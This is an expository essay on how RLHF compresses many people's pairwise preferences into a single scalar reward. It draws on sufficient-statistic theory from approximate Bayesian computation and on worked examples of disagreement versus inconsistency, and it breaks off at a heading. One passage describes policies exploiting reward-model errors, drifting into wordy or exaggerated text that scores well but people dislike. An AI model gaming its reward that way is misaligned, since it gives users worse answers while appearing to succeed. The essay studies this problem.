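# What Is Lost When Human Preferences Are Compressed into a Scalar Reward

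## How comparisons by many people become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that generates text, using people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single real number called the scalar reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, a retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

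Comparisons are useful for tasks such as writing a poem, which can't be checked against an answer key. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Judging is also much easier than writing, and people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

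A scalar reward reduces many people's judgements to one number per answer. This makes it what statisticians call a summary statistic, a function of the data that is kept in place of the data. A summary statistic is sufficient if, under an assumed model, it preserves everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity. This raises the questions of which parts of people's preferences the reward preserves, and whether the missing parts would have changed what the language model learned to do.

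### From prompts to labels

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chosen partly by a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and over 96% of the data was in English. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

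The contractors also graded answers from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as invented facts and harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used this information to evaluate their models, but the reward formula does not include it. Other developers collect graded comparisons ("A much better", "A slightly better"), but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model.

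A label reflects the instructions a labeler was given as well as the labeler's own taste. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences among those that shaped the model.

### From labels to a score

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to one prompt, it assumes that

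P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Fitting means choosing r to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is done by summing log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons in the dataset and adjusting r until the sum stops rising. If 100 people compare A with B and 70 choose A, the sum for this pair is 70 log σ(d) + 30 log σ(−d), where d is the gap r(A) − r(B). It peaks where σ(d) = 0.7, so d is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This gap depends only on the pooled win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses A over B, and not on who the 70 were or how strongly they felt.

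In a real system, r is a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

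Because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, developers don't need many votes on each pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues paid only one contractor to label most comparisons, so most pairs have no observed win rate. The network estimates one from similar pairs. When two contractors disagree, the only evidence is opposing labels on similar prompts.

The resulting scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices, so Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of answers that the contractors had written themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says that it is not claiming human values are scalar. That interpretation seems right. People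 can use the model without committing to a theory of value, though the approximation may still have drawbacks.

### From the score to a trained model

A language model defines a policy: for each prompt x, a probability π(y | x) for every possible answer y. The last stage of RLHF adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

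KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over all answers y

The KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is zero when their distributions are the same, and it grows as the trained model puts weight on answers that were improbable at the start. If the starting model gives two answers 50% each and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

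The penalty is used because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues explain that even when its errors are small on average, optimisation favours answers that the reward model greatly overrates, and the language model drifts into repetitive, wordy or exaggerated prose that scores well but that people dislike. Staying close to the starting model keeps the answers in the region that the labels cover. The same divergence also appears one stage earlier, when the reward model is fitted. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the observed choices and the predicted ones.

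For a given reward, the best policy π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If two answers were equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by 0.85, the trained model gives the favoured answer 70% of the time when β is 1, which happens to match the win rate. When β is 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time. The same divided preferences can therefore produce a policy that reflects the division or one that almost always gives the favoured answer, depending on β, which developers tune largely to keep training stable.

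Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. It is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues note that it still assumes a scalar utility and the Bradley–Terry link. DPO therefore still compresses preferences, but leaves no separate reward model to inspect.

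Judged by labellers' preferences, the method worked very well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and preferred even a version with a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized original. They also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the left-out group with 69.6%. A scalar reward learned from some people's choices evidently captures much of what others prefer, at least among contractors who had passed the same screening test.

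### Scalar rewards in 2026

Reward models of this kind remain common, though other methods are now used alongside them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision-making models, describes the Bradley–Terry formulation as dominant in current reward modeling. In one recent example, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 participants, fitted five small networks to them, and averaged the five outputs into a single reward.

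For mathematics and code, developers can use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer or runs tests on it. For open-ended tasks, some use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another language model uses to grade the answer. The chip company NVIDIA combines several of these methods. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training in 21 environments, from mathematics to safety, some of them with rubrics, and then a separate RLHF stage. The reward model in that stage is generative, meaning it is a language model that writes its assessment as text, but it too learned from human preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller model in the family, explains that NVIDIA uses generative reward models because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and are harder to exploit. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced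 conventional scalar reward models with a rubric-guided generative one that needs only a small set of human annotations.

Training with rubrics or automatic verifiers still uses a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers combine a rubric's separate marks into a scalar reward, and a verifier's pass or fail is already a scalar. Liu and colleagues see verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since no automatic checker covers tone or helpfulness. It is hard to establish how much the largest companies still depend on rewards fitted to human comparisons because, as Lambert notes, outsiders cannot inspect industrial RLHF.

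### Population One

Population One is a small invented example in which every quantity is known, so the losses are easier to follow. A utility is a number for how much one person values one answer, and the population is the distribution of utilities across the people whose preferences are meant to count. This example has two groups of people and three answers to one prompt, P, H and G.

| | Share of people | P | H | G |
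|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Minority | 30% | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean utility | | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The bottom row assumes that one person's 1.0 is worth as much as another's. Economists have long disputed such comparisons.

Everyone picks whichever answer they value more. The majority chooses P over H, P over G and H over G, and the minority chooses the opposite, so the majority's choice in each pair has a pooled win rate of 0.7. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these choices ranks P first, although P has the lowest mean utility.

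Between them, 100 people from Population One hold 300 utilities, one per person for each of the three answers. If each person compares every pair, the developers receive 300 one-bit labels. Pooling the labels removes the record of who gave them and leaves three win rates. The reward model fits three scores to these rates, but only the differences between scores matter, so it has two free numbers. Training uses those two numbers and the starting model to produce one probability distribution over answers. Under a weak penalty, nearly all of the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. Later stages cannot use a stage's output to recover what that stage dropped, so the two score differences don't show that 30 people valued P at nothing.

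Describing RLHF as a chain of compressions is an interpretation of the standard account, though each step is an ordinary part of the method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism, drawn from the study of voting. It argues that fitting one reward to labels from diverse people already aggregates their preferences, in an opaque or flawed way. Developers thus apply a voting rule they did not choose. Outsiders have also had little chance to examine the result. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) complained that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

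### What a 70% win rate can mean

A reward gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% win rate, which can arise in very different ways. In Population One, people persistently disagree, so if everybody were asked again tomorrow, the same 70% would choose P over H. But a 70% win rate would also appear if people all had the same tastes and were inconsistent, each choosing P seven times in ten because the answers are close or their attention wanders.

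Labels could also differ because the criteria conflict. Perhaps everyone agrees that one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful, and the label depends on which quality the labeller was told to put first. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions correctly could give the same pair of answers opposite labels without changing their opinion of either.

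More labels will average out inconsistency, and clearer instructions may resolve a conflict between criteria. Neither helps with persistent disagreement, where any answer the model gives will leave somebody worse off than another answer would have.

The rate at which annotators agree does not show whether they have different preferences or choose inconsistently. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If, to simplify, every pair of answers split the contractors in the same proportion, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. This could happen if a fixed 16% of contractors preferred the other answer, or if all of them had the same preferences but each strayed from their usual choice 16% of the time. Distinguishing these explanations requires asking the same person the same question more than once.

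Some researchers give each annotator a reliability parameter b, so that the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ(b(r(A) − r(B))). Liu and colleagues review several versions. The parameter measures how closely a person's choices follow the shared reward. This works well for inconsistent annotators, but the model still has only one reward for everyone. In Population One, the minority ranks the three answers in the reverse of the majority's order. Fitting the reliability model to this population without allowing negative values of b gives the minority a reliability of zero, although by construction each of them always chooses the answer they value more.

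## Sufficient statistics, and how to measure what a summary loses

Statisticians have a theory of what is lost when a few numbers replace a large dataset. Much of it comes from approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a way of estimating the unknown settings of a simulation by comparing its output with real data. ABC first became popular in population genetics, where researchers can simulate how DNA changes over generations but often can't calculate the probability of a particular set of samples. The theory's definitions hold for any summary of any data, but no published work appears to apply ABC theory to reward models in full, so the parallels with RLHF are analogies rather than established results.

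### Estimation by simulation

Bayesian inference starts from a prior π(θ), a probability distribution that describes beliefs about an unknown quantity θ before anyone sees the data y. The likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of the data for each value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior p(θ | y), which describes beliefs afterwards. ABC is useful when researchers can generate data for any θ but can't calculate the likelihood. Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, set out its simplest form, rejection sampling:

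1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulation with that value to produce an artificial dataset y.
3. Calculate the summary S(y).
4. Keep θ if S(y) lies within a tolerance h of the real data's summary, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until there are enough kept values.

Values of θ that often produce data like the real data are more likely to pass step 4, so the kept values approximate the posterior. If step 4 required an exact match of the whole dataset, each θ would pass with probability p(y | θ), and the kept values would be exact draws from the posterior.

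But exact matches are rare. Sisson and colleagues estimated how densely microscopic particles occur in a block of steel from one slice containing 112 of them. When they required a simulated count of exactly 112, they kept about 25,000 of 5 million draws, or 0.5%. Letting the count differ by up to 20 raised this to 20.5%, but made the estimate noticeably less precise.

That example has only one number to match. Sisson and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations from the g-and-k distribution, a flexible curve with four parameters, and kept the parameter values from the closest 0.5% of 100,000 attempts to match them. When they compared whole datasets, the kept values were far from the true parameters. Two sets of 1,000 random numbers almost never resemble each other, even when the same parameters produced both, so even the closest attempts matched poorly. When they instead compared four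 numbers calculated from the octiles, the points that divide the data into eighths, the true parameters lay in the middle of the kept values. Discarding most of the data improved the estimate because long summaries are hard to match.

The tolerance and the summary cause different errors. More computing power allows a smaller tolerance, but nothing done after the compression can recover the information the summary dropped. Hoffmann and Onnela (2026) point out in *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* that as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the distribution of the kept values of θ converges to p(θ | S(y)), the posterior given the summary, rather than the posterior given the data.

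### Summaries that lose nothing

A summary S is sufficient for θ if p(θ | S(y)) = p(θ | y) for every prior and essentially every dataset. The summary then supports the same conclusions about θ as the full data. Under an older definition, S is sufficient if the distribution of the data given S does not depend on θ. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, notes that the two definitions are equivalent when θ is finite-dimensional.

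The Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem, which *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) states in an appendix, gives a way to check. S is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors:

p(y | θ) = h(y) × g(S(y), θ)

The first factor does not involve θ, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled to add up to one. The second depends on the data only through S.

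Sisson and colleagues give a small example. Two experiments have five trials each, every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, and the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The experiments produce 1 and 2 successes. For general counts y₁ and y₂, and writing C(5, y) for the number of ways to choose y trials out of five, the likelihood is

C(5, y₁) C(5, y₂) × θ^(y₁ + y₂) (1 − θ)^(10 − y₁ − y₂)

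The part that involves θ depends only on the total, y₁ + y₂, so the total is sufficient. Three successes in ten trials give a posterior mean of 1/3 however they fall between the experiments. The pair of counts is also sufficient, with or without its order, but takes longer to match by simulation:

| What has to match | Results that match | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Both counts, in order | (1, 2) | 5/132, or 3.8% |
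| Both counts, in any order | (1, 2), (2, 1) | 5/66, or 7.6% |
| The total | (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3), (3, 0) | 1/11, or 9.1% |

All three versions lead to the correct posterior. The total is a minimal sufficient statistic, which means it discards as much as possible without losing information about θ.

### Why short sufficient statistics are rare

In the 1930s, Darmois, Pitman and Koopman worked out which models allow a sufficient statistic that stays the same size however much data arrives. Their theorem concerns independent draws from one distribution, under regularity conditions that include a fixed range of possible values. Only exponential families have such a statistic. These are the distributions that can be written as

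p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · t(x) − A(θ))

where t(x) is a fixed list of features of an observation, η(θ) gives their weights, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of n observations adds their exponents, so the sum of t(x) over the observations is sufficient. The normal, binomial and Poisson distributions are all of this kind. For other models, as *Bayesian Indirect Inference Using a Parametric Auxiliary Model* (2015) puts the theorem, the dimension of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size.

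The theorem needs the condition about possible values. If observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is sufficient, although these distributions are not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys, an early champion of Bayesian statistics, left the condition out and that the uniform distribution is a counterexample to his version.

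Prangle points out that researchers generally don't need ABC for exponential families, because they can calculate the likelihood. Those who do need ABC usually have to accept a summary that loses information. For example, a mixture of two normal distributions, which might describe two groups of people whose membership nobody recorded, is not in the exponential family.

Comparisons between a fixed set of answers are an exception, because the possible observations are finite and one can count how often each occurs. In Population One, a person who compares all three pairs produces one of eight patterns of choices. If people are independent draws from the population, the counts of the eight patterns are sufficient under any model of how people choose. But the number of possible patterns doubles with every added comparison and passes a million at 20. Real labellers also see different prompts,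 so hardly any two would share a pattern.

### Measuring the loss

Sufficiency is all or nothing, and most summaries fall short of it. Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, measure how far by taking the KL divergence between the posterior given the data and the posterior given the summary, averaged over the datasets that the model might produce. This average has a simple interpretation in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(θ; Y) is the average amount that seeing Y reduces uncertainty about θ. Its unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The identity is

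E[KL(p(θ | Y) ‖ p(θ | S))] = I(θ; Y | S) = I(θ; Y) − I(θ; S)

The middle term is the information about θ that the data Y adds once the summary S is known. The right-hand side is the information about θ in the data minus the information about θ in the summary. They are equal because S is computed from Y, so Y and S together contain no more information about θ than Y alone. I(θ; Y) is therefore I(θ; S) plus whatever Y adds to S.

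For example, let θ be the true explanation of a 70% win rate, either persistent disagreement or inconsistency, each with prior probability 0.5. One randomly chosen person compares P with H on two occasions. Under persistent disagreement the person gives the same answer both times. Under inconsistency each answer is P with probability 0.7, independently of the other.

Two different answers prove inconsistency. Two P answers raise the probability of persistent disagreement to 59%, and two H answers raise it to 77%. On average, the pair of answers provides 0.185 of the ln 2 (0.693) nats needed to settle which explanation is correct. The first answer alone provides none, since it is P 70% of the time under either explanation. A developer who keeps only the first answer therefore loses all 0.185 nats, as does one who follows the usual practice of asking only once.

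A summary is no use until somebody turns it into an estimate of θ. Bansal and colleagues call this step the decoder. If the decoder reports a distribution Q in place of the correct p(θ | S), a second identity splits the total error:

E[KL(p(θ | Y) ‖ Q)] = E[KL(p(θ | Y) ‖ p(θ | S))] + E[KL(p(θ | S) ‖ Q)]

The first term on the right is the loss in the summary, and the second is the decoder's error. Better training can shrink only the second. Something similar seems to apply to reward models. A larger network may predict pooled win rates more accurately, but that accuracy doesn't measure the information missing from the labels.

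### How statisticians choose summaries

Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, start from what the analyst wants to estimate. They prove that if the aim is to minimise squared error, the best summary is the posterior mean of each parameter. The analyst doesn't know the posterior mean in advance, so they estimate it:

1. Run a rough ABC analysis, if necessary, to find the plausible region for θ.
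2. Simulate many pairs of θ and data from that region.
3. Fit a regression that predicts θ from features of the data.
4. Run ABC again with the regression's predictions as the summaries.

This reduces any dataset to one number per parameter, but the result applies only to squared error. Fearnhead and Prangle note that the posterior median would be needed instead for absolute error.

A mean can also be a poor description of the posterior. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, simulate a ball thrown with fixed force. A distance of 13 metres is consistent with a low throw or a high one but not with one in between, so the average of the plausible angles may be one that could not have produced the throw. Hoffmann and Onnela give a worse case, in which the size of θ can be inferred from the data but its sign cannot. The posterior mean is then zero for every dataset,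 so as a summary it contains no information. Averaging over people carries a similar risk. The mean utility of P in Population One is 0.70, but no one in that population has a utility of 0.70 for P.

Other methods aim for sufficiency itself. In 2008, Joyce and Marjoram proposed building a summary one statistic at a time. As Prangle describes it, they run ABC with and without a candidate statistic, sort the kept values of θ into histogram bins, and include the candidate if any bin changes by more than chance would explain. When no remaining candidate causes such a change, they call the summary approximately sufficient. The histograms limit the method to one parameter.

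Hoffmann and Onnela also object that the test compares posteriors by the largest ratio between them, which may occur where both are practically zero. For two bell curves with the same centre and very slightly different widths, the ratio has no upper limit. They add that every informative candidate would pass the test with unlimited computing power, so what counts as "approximately" sufficient depends partly on how much computing power the analyst has.

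In 2010, Nunes and Balding suggested choosing the statistics that leave the least uncertainty about θ, measured by the entropy of the posterior for the observed data. This rule can fail because surprising data should sometimes make people less certain. In one of Hoffmann and Onnela's examples, the entropy rises from 1.36 before the data to 1.47 after, so the rule would reject a sufficient statistic. They found that this happens for 30% of the datasets their example can produce.

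They fix this by averaging the entropy over all the datasets that the model might generate, which lowers it to 0.87 in the same example. Minimising this expected posterior entropy is equivalent to maximising I(θ; S), and therefore to minimising the loss in the first identity. It is also easy to estimate by training a network to predict a distribution for θ from the summary, then averaging the negative log probability that the network gives to the true θ.

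Hoffmann and Onnela call the result optimal rather than sufficient because an optimal summary is only the best of those under consideration, which may all be poor. Which summary is best can also depend on the prior. In another of their examples, θ controls the variance of the data when it is negative and the mean when it is positive. With a prior concentrated on negative values, the logarithm of the sample variance provides 0.70 nats of information about θ, while the sample mean provides 0.02. With a prior concentrated on positive values, the sample mean provides 0.98 nats and the log variance provides none.

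Researchers now often use neural networks to choose summary statistics. In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, Li and Tang (2026) use simulated pairs of θ and data to jointly train one network that compresses each dataset and another that turns the summary into a posterior. Theory for such methods had lagged behind practice because a dataset of n observations has at least n dimensions, and general-purpose estimators quickly lose accuracy as the dimension grows. Li and Tang prove that, for exponential families and for large samples from smooth distributions, the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with n when the summary is learned.

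Fearnhead and Prangle's regression, the expected-entropy criterion and the neural methods all use simulations in which the true θ is known. In RLHF, nobody knows the true utilities of the people who label answers, so developers cannot grade a reward by how well it preserves those utilities. They train it to predict labels instead.

### Sufficient for which model, and for what purpose

In the two-experiment example, the total was sufficient because both experiments shared one probability of success. Suppose instead that each has its own, θ₁ and θ₂, with independent uniform priors. A result of (5, 0) now means something quite different from (2, 3), although both total 5. The estimates in this table are posterior means:

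| Successes | θ₁ | θ₂ | Average of the two | Difference, θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.14 |

The total is no longer sufficient, because it can't distinguish the two rows. But keeping only the total loses nothing if the goal is to estimate the average with the least squared error, since the best estimate is always (total + 2)/14. The total is decision-sufficient for that goal, meaning that it preserves enough to make the same choice as with the full information, but it is useless for estimating the difference.

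If the experiments are two equal groups of labellers, and a success means choosing answer A over answer B, the total gives a good estimate of overall support for A but doesn't show whether the groups disagree. Win totals are also sufficient in a Bradley–Terry model with one shared score per answer, but they are no longer sufficient if the scores differ between people.

Prediction can require a different summary from parameter estimation. *On predictive inference for intractable models via approximate Bayesian computation* distinguishes sufficiency for a model's parameters from other sufficiency conditions that arise in forecasting. For instance, a weather forecaster might estimate a model's parameters from long-run averages but still need today's temperature to predict tomorrow's.

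A summary used to choose actions may need to keep much less information. In *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013) used ABC to choose actions in an environment whose dynamics were uncertain. They drew candidate simulators from a prior, ran each one, and accepted the first whose average total reward was close to the observed average. They then computed a good policy for that simulator. Average reward is far from a sufficient statistic for an environment's dynamics, but they argue that a sufficient statistic may be unnecessary when the aim is a good policy rather than an accurate model, and they report reasonably good performance.

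This is probably also the best argument for scalar rewards. A developer who has to pick one answer to each prompt doesn't need to reconstruct everyone's utilities. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what counts as the best answer.

### One number can carry a great deal

A single real number can encode almost anything, because it has infinitely many digits, so the reward being a single number alone doesn't explain the losses in RLHF. For example, we can encode Population One as the majority's share, 70, followed by the six utilities multiplied by ten: 10, 09, 08, 00, 09, 10. Writing these digits in order after a decimal point gives 0.70100908000910, from which anyone who knows the code can recover the whole table.

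Bansal and colleagues therefore measure a summary by its rate, I(Y; S), which is the amount of information it carries about the data, relevant or not. They find the exact trade-off between rate and loss in a simple case. Let θ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and let each of n observations equal θ plus independent normal noise with variance σ². If a = nτ²/σ², the data contain ½ ln(1 + a) nats about θ, and the smallest loss possible at rate R is

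½ ln(1 + a e^(−2R))

With 100 observations and both variances equal to 1, a is 100 and the data contain 2.31 nats. The formula then gives these results:

| Rate (nats) | Smallest loss (nats) | Standard deviation of θ given the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 |

The data contain 2.31 nats of information about θ, and even the best 1-nat summary loses more than half of it. A 3-nat summary has more than enough capacity to hold all of it, but still loses a little because part of that capacity is used to reproduce noise.

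The mean of all 100 observations is sufficient for θ, so it loses no information about θ, while the mean of the first 25 loses 0.68 nats. Both summaries are single numbers that require an infinite rate to transmit exactly, so neither a summary's dimension nor its rate determines how much information it preserves about θ.

The necessary rate also grows with the amount of data, because more observations narrow the posterior and a summary has to be more precise to represent it. Bansal and colleagues show that in standard models with d parameters and n observations, keeping the loss below a fixed level takes a rate of at least about (d/2) ln n. In the normal example, going from 100 observations to 10,000 raises this minimum by 2.3 nats, even though the sufficient statistic is still one number.

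The best summary at a limited rate is the sample mean with random noise added. Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that, for models in which no observation rules out any value of θ, some randomised summary beats every deterministic one whenever the rate is too low to preserve everything. Adding noise reduces the capacity a summary needs by more than it reduces accuracy, and the freed capacity can be used for a finer summary. The advantage can be small. In a test with eight coin flips, Bansal and colleagues checked all 21,147 ways of grouping the nine possible counts of heads, and randomising gained at most about 0.036 nats over the best mixtures of these groupings.

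In their experiments with neural summaries, they compared network architectures at equal rates and found that the ranking changed with the rate. A summary that does better than another may encode the data more efficiently, or it may carry more information. It seems sensible to consider both explanations when a richer reward model outperforms a scalar one.

The spare digits of a scalar reward cannot be used to store extra information, because only differences between scores affect the predicted choices and the trained policy. If the digits encoded a table, the reward would predict absurd choices, and training would push the language model towards whichever answer had the largest code.

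Reward differences must also add up. If 70% of people choose P over H and 70% choose H over G, each reward gap is about 0.85, so the gap between P and G must be about 1.69, and the predicted win rate for P over G is 84%. The actual rate in Population One is 70%, so no three scores can reproduce all three win rates.

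## What is lost when people can only choose between two answers

Sufficiency is a relation between a summary and the data it came from. In RLHF, the data are already a summary, because each label reduces everything a person thinks about two answers to one bit. Collecting more labels of the same kind can't restore the information lost in that reduction.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. The pooled win rate of P over H in Population One is identifiable because estimates of it approach 70% as labels accumulate. But even unlimited labels of this kind would leave undetermined much of what a developer might want to know about the people whose choices produced that rate.

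### What the labels record

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and make no assumption about how people choose. Each entry consists of a prompt x, a winning answer and a losing one. If P(x, y, y′) is the frequency of entries in which y beats y′, the data determine

ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

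This is the pooled win rate for every pair that somebody compared. A Bradley–Terry reward can match these rates exactly only if we can assign each answer y a positive number h(y) so that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y) to h(y′). No three such numbers reproduce Population One's win rates.

When no reward matches every preference rate, fitting finds the closest one in KL divergence. Pukdee and colleagues prove that each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends partly on which pairs the developers chose to show people. They also note that an exact match is guaranteed when the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. Developers can arrange this by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones, but then no person chooses between the answers.

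### Three explanations for one win rate

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what a developer who knows a win rate exactly can infer about the people whose choices produced it. In the paper's model, each person has a stable type and on any occasion may prefer the first answer, prefer the second, or do neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals, indecision and answers the person finds impossible to compare. A person who prefers neither but has to choose flips a fair coin.

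Let m be one person's probability of preferring P minus their probability of preferring H. It is 1 for somebody who always prefers P, −1 for somebody who always prefers H, and 0 for somebody with no leaning. The model has three quantities for each pair of answers:

- μ, the average of m over the population, which gives the overall direction of preference
- τ, the variance of m between people, which measures persistent disagreement
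- α, the share of responses that are neither one answer nor the other

With anonymous forced choices, the probability of a label for P is (1 + μ)/2. The win rate therefore fixes μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it leaves τ and α free to take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Somebody who answers "neither" a fraction a of the time expresses a preference the other 1 − a of the time, so neither the size of m nor m² can exceed 1 − a. Averaging these two bounds over the population gives the two inequalities. The proof also constructs a population for every point in the region, so no analysis of the same labels could shrink the region.

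For an even split, μ is 0 and the region is at its largest. It includes a population in which everyone wavers, preferring each answer half the time (τ = 0, α = 0); one in which half the people always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other (τ = 1, α = 0); and one in which nobody has a preference and every label is a coin flip (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer might want to average out the noise in the wavering population, personalise answers for the divided one, and ask the indifferent one a different question. But any test that uses only the labels to tell two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

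For P against H in Population One, μ is 0.4. That allows α to be as high as 0.6, and τ to be as high as 0.84 when α is zero. All three populations in this table choose P 70% of the time:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population One: 70% always prefer P, 30% always prefer H | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers P seven times in ten | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
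| 40% always prefer P, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% |

In the last population nobody prefers H at all, yet H still collects 30% of the votes.

### Asking twice and allowing abstentions

The populations differ in the final column, so repeating the question separates them. Score a label as +1 for P and −1 for H. If one person answers twice, and the two answers are independent apart from that person's stable leaning, the expected product of the scores is m². Averaging over people and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, which is τ. Saravanan and colleagues derive an equivalent form that is easier to use:

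τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with themself)

In Population One, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0), or 0.84. For the population that prefers P seven times in ten, the two rates are equal, so τ is zero.

The same formula applies to the InstructGPT contractors, who disagreed with one another 27.4% of the time. τ would average about 0.35 if each contractor would have reversed 10% of their own labels on a second look, and zero if each would have reversed 27.4%.

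Asking people the same question twice doesn't reveal α. Suppose that in one population 40% always prefer P and 60% have no preference. In another, half the people choose P 94.5% of the time and the other half choose it 45.5% of the time, always on the basis of some preference. Both populations produce the same proportions of labels, and the same proportions of label pairs when people answer twice. To distinguish them, the developer has to let people decline to choose. The share who decline is then α, and μ is the share choosing P minus the share choosing H.

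Abstentions alone can't separate Population One from the population that prefers P seven times in ten, because nobody abstains in either. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeats and abstentions, but only for a sample of the data. Saravanan and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people, using a rule that decided whether to average, personalise or ask again. The rule did little better than chance with ordinary labels, and it recovered all three decisions reliably only with both kinds of extra data. They generated the simulations from the theory itself, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real annotators.

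Real annotators may also break the assumptions. If people with no preference tend to pick the longer answer, μ reflects both their habit and other people's tastes. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make ordinary noise look like persistent disagreement. Waiting longer between the two questions would reduce that problem but give people time to change their minds. Even an accurate τ doesn't establish a difference in values because, as Saravanan and colleagues point out, it also reflects stable differences in how people read the task.

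### How strongly people feel

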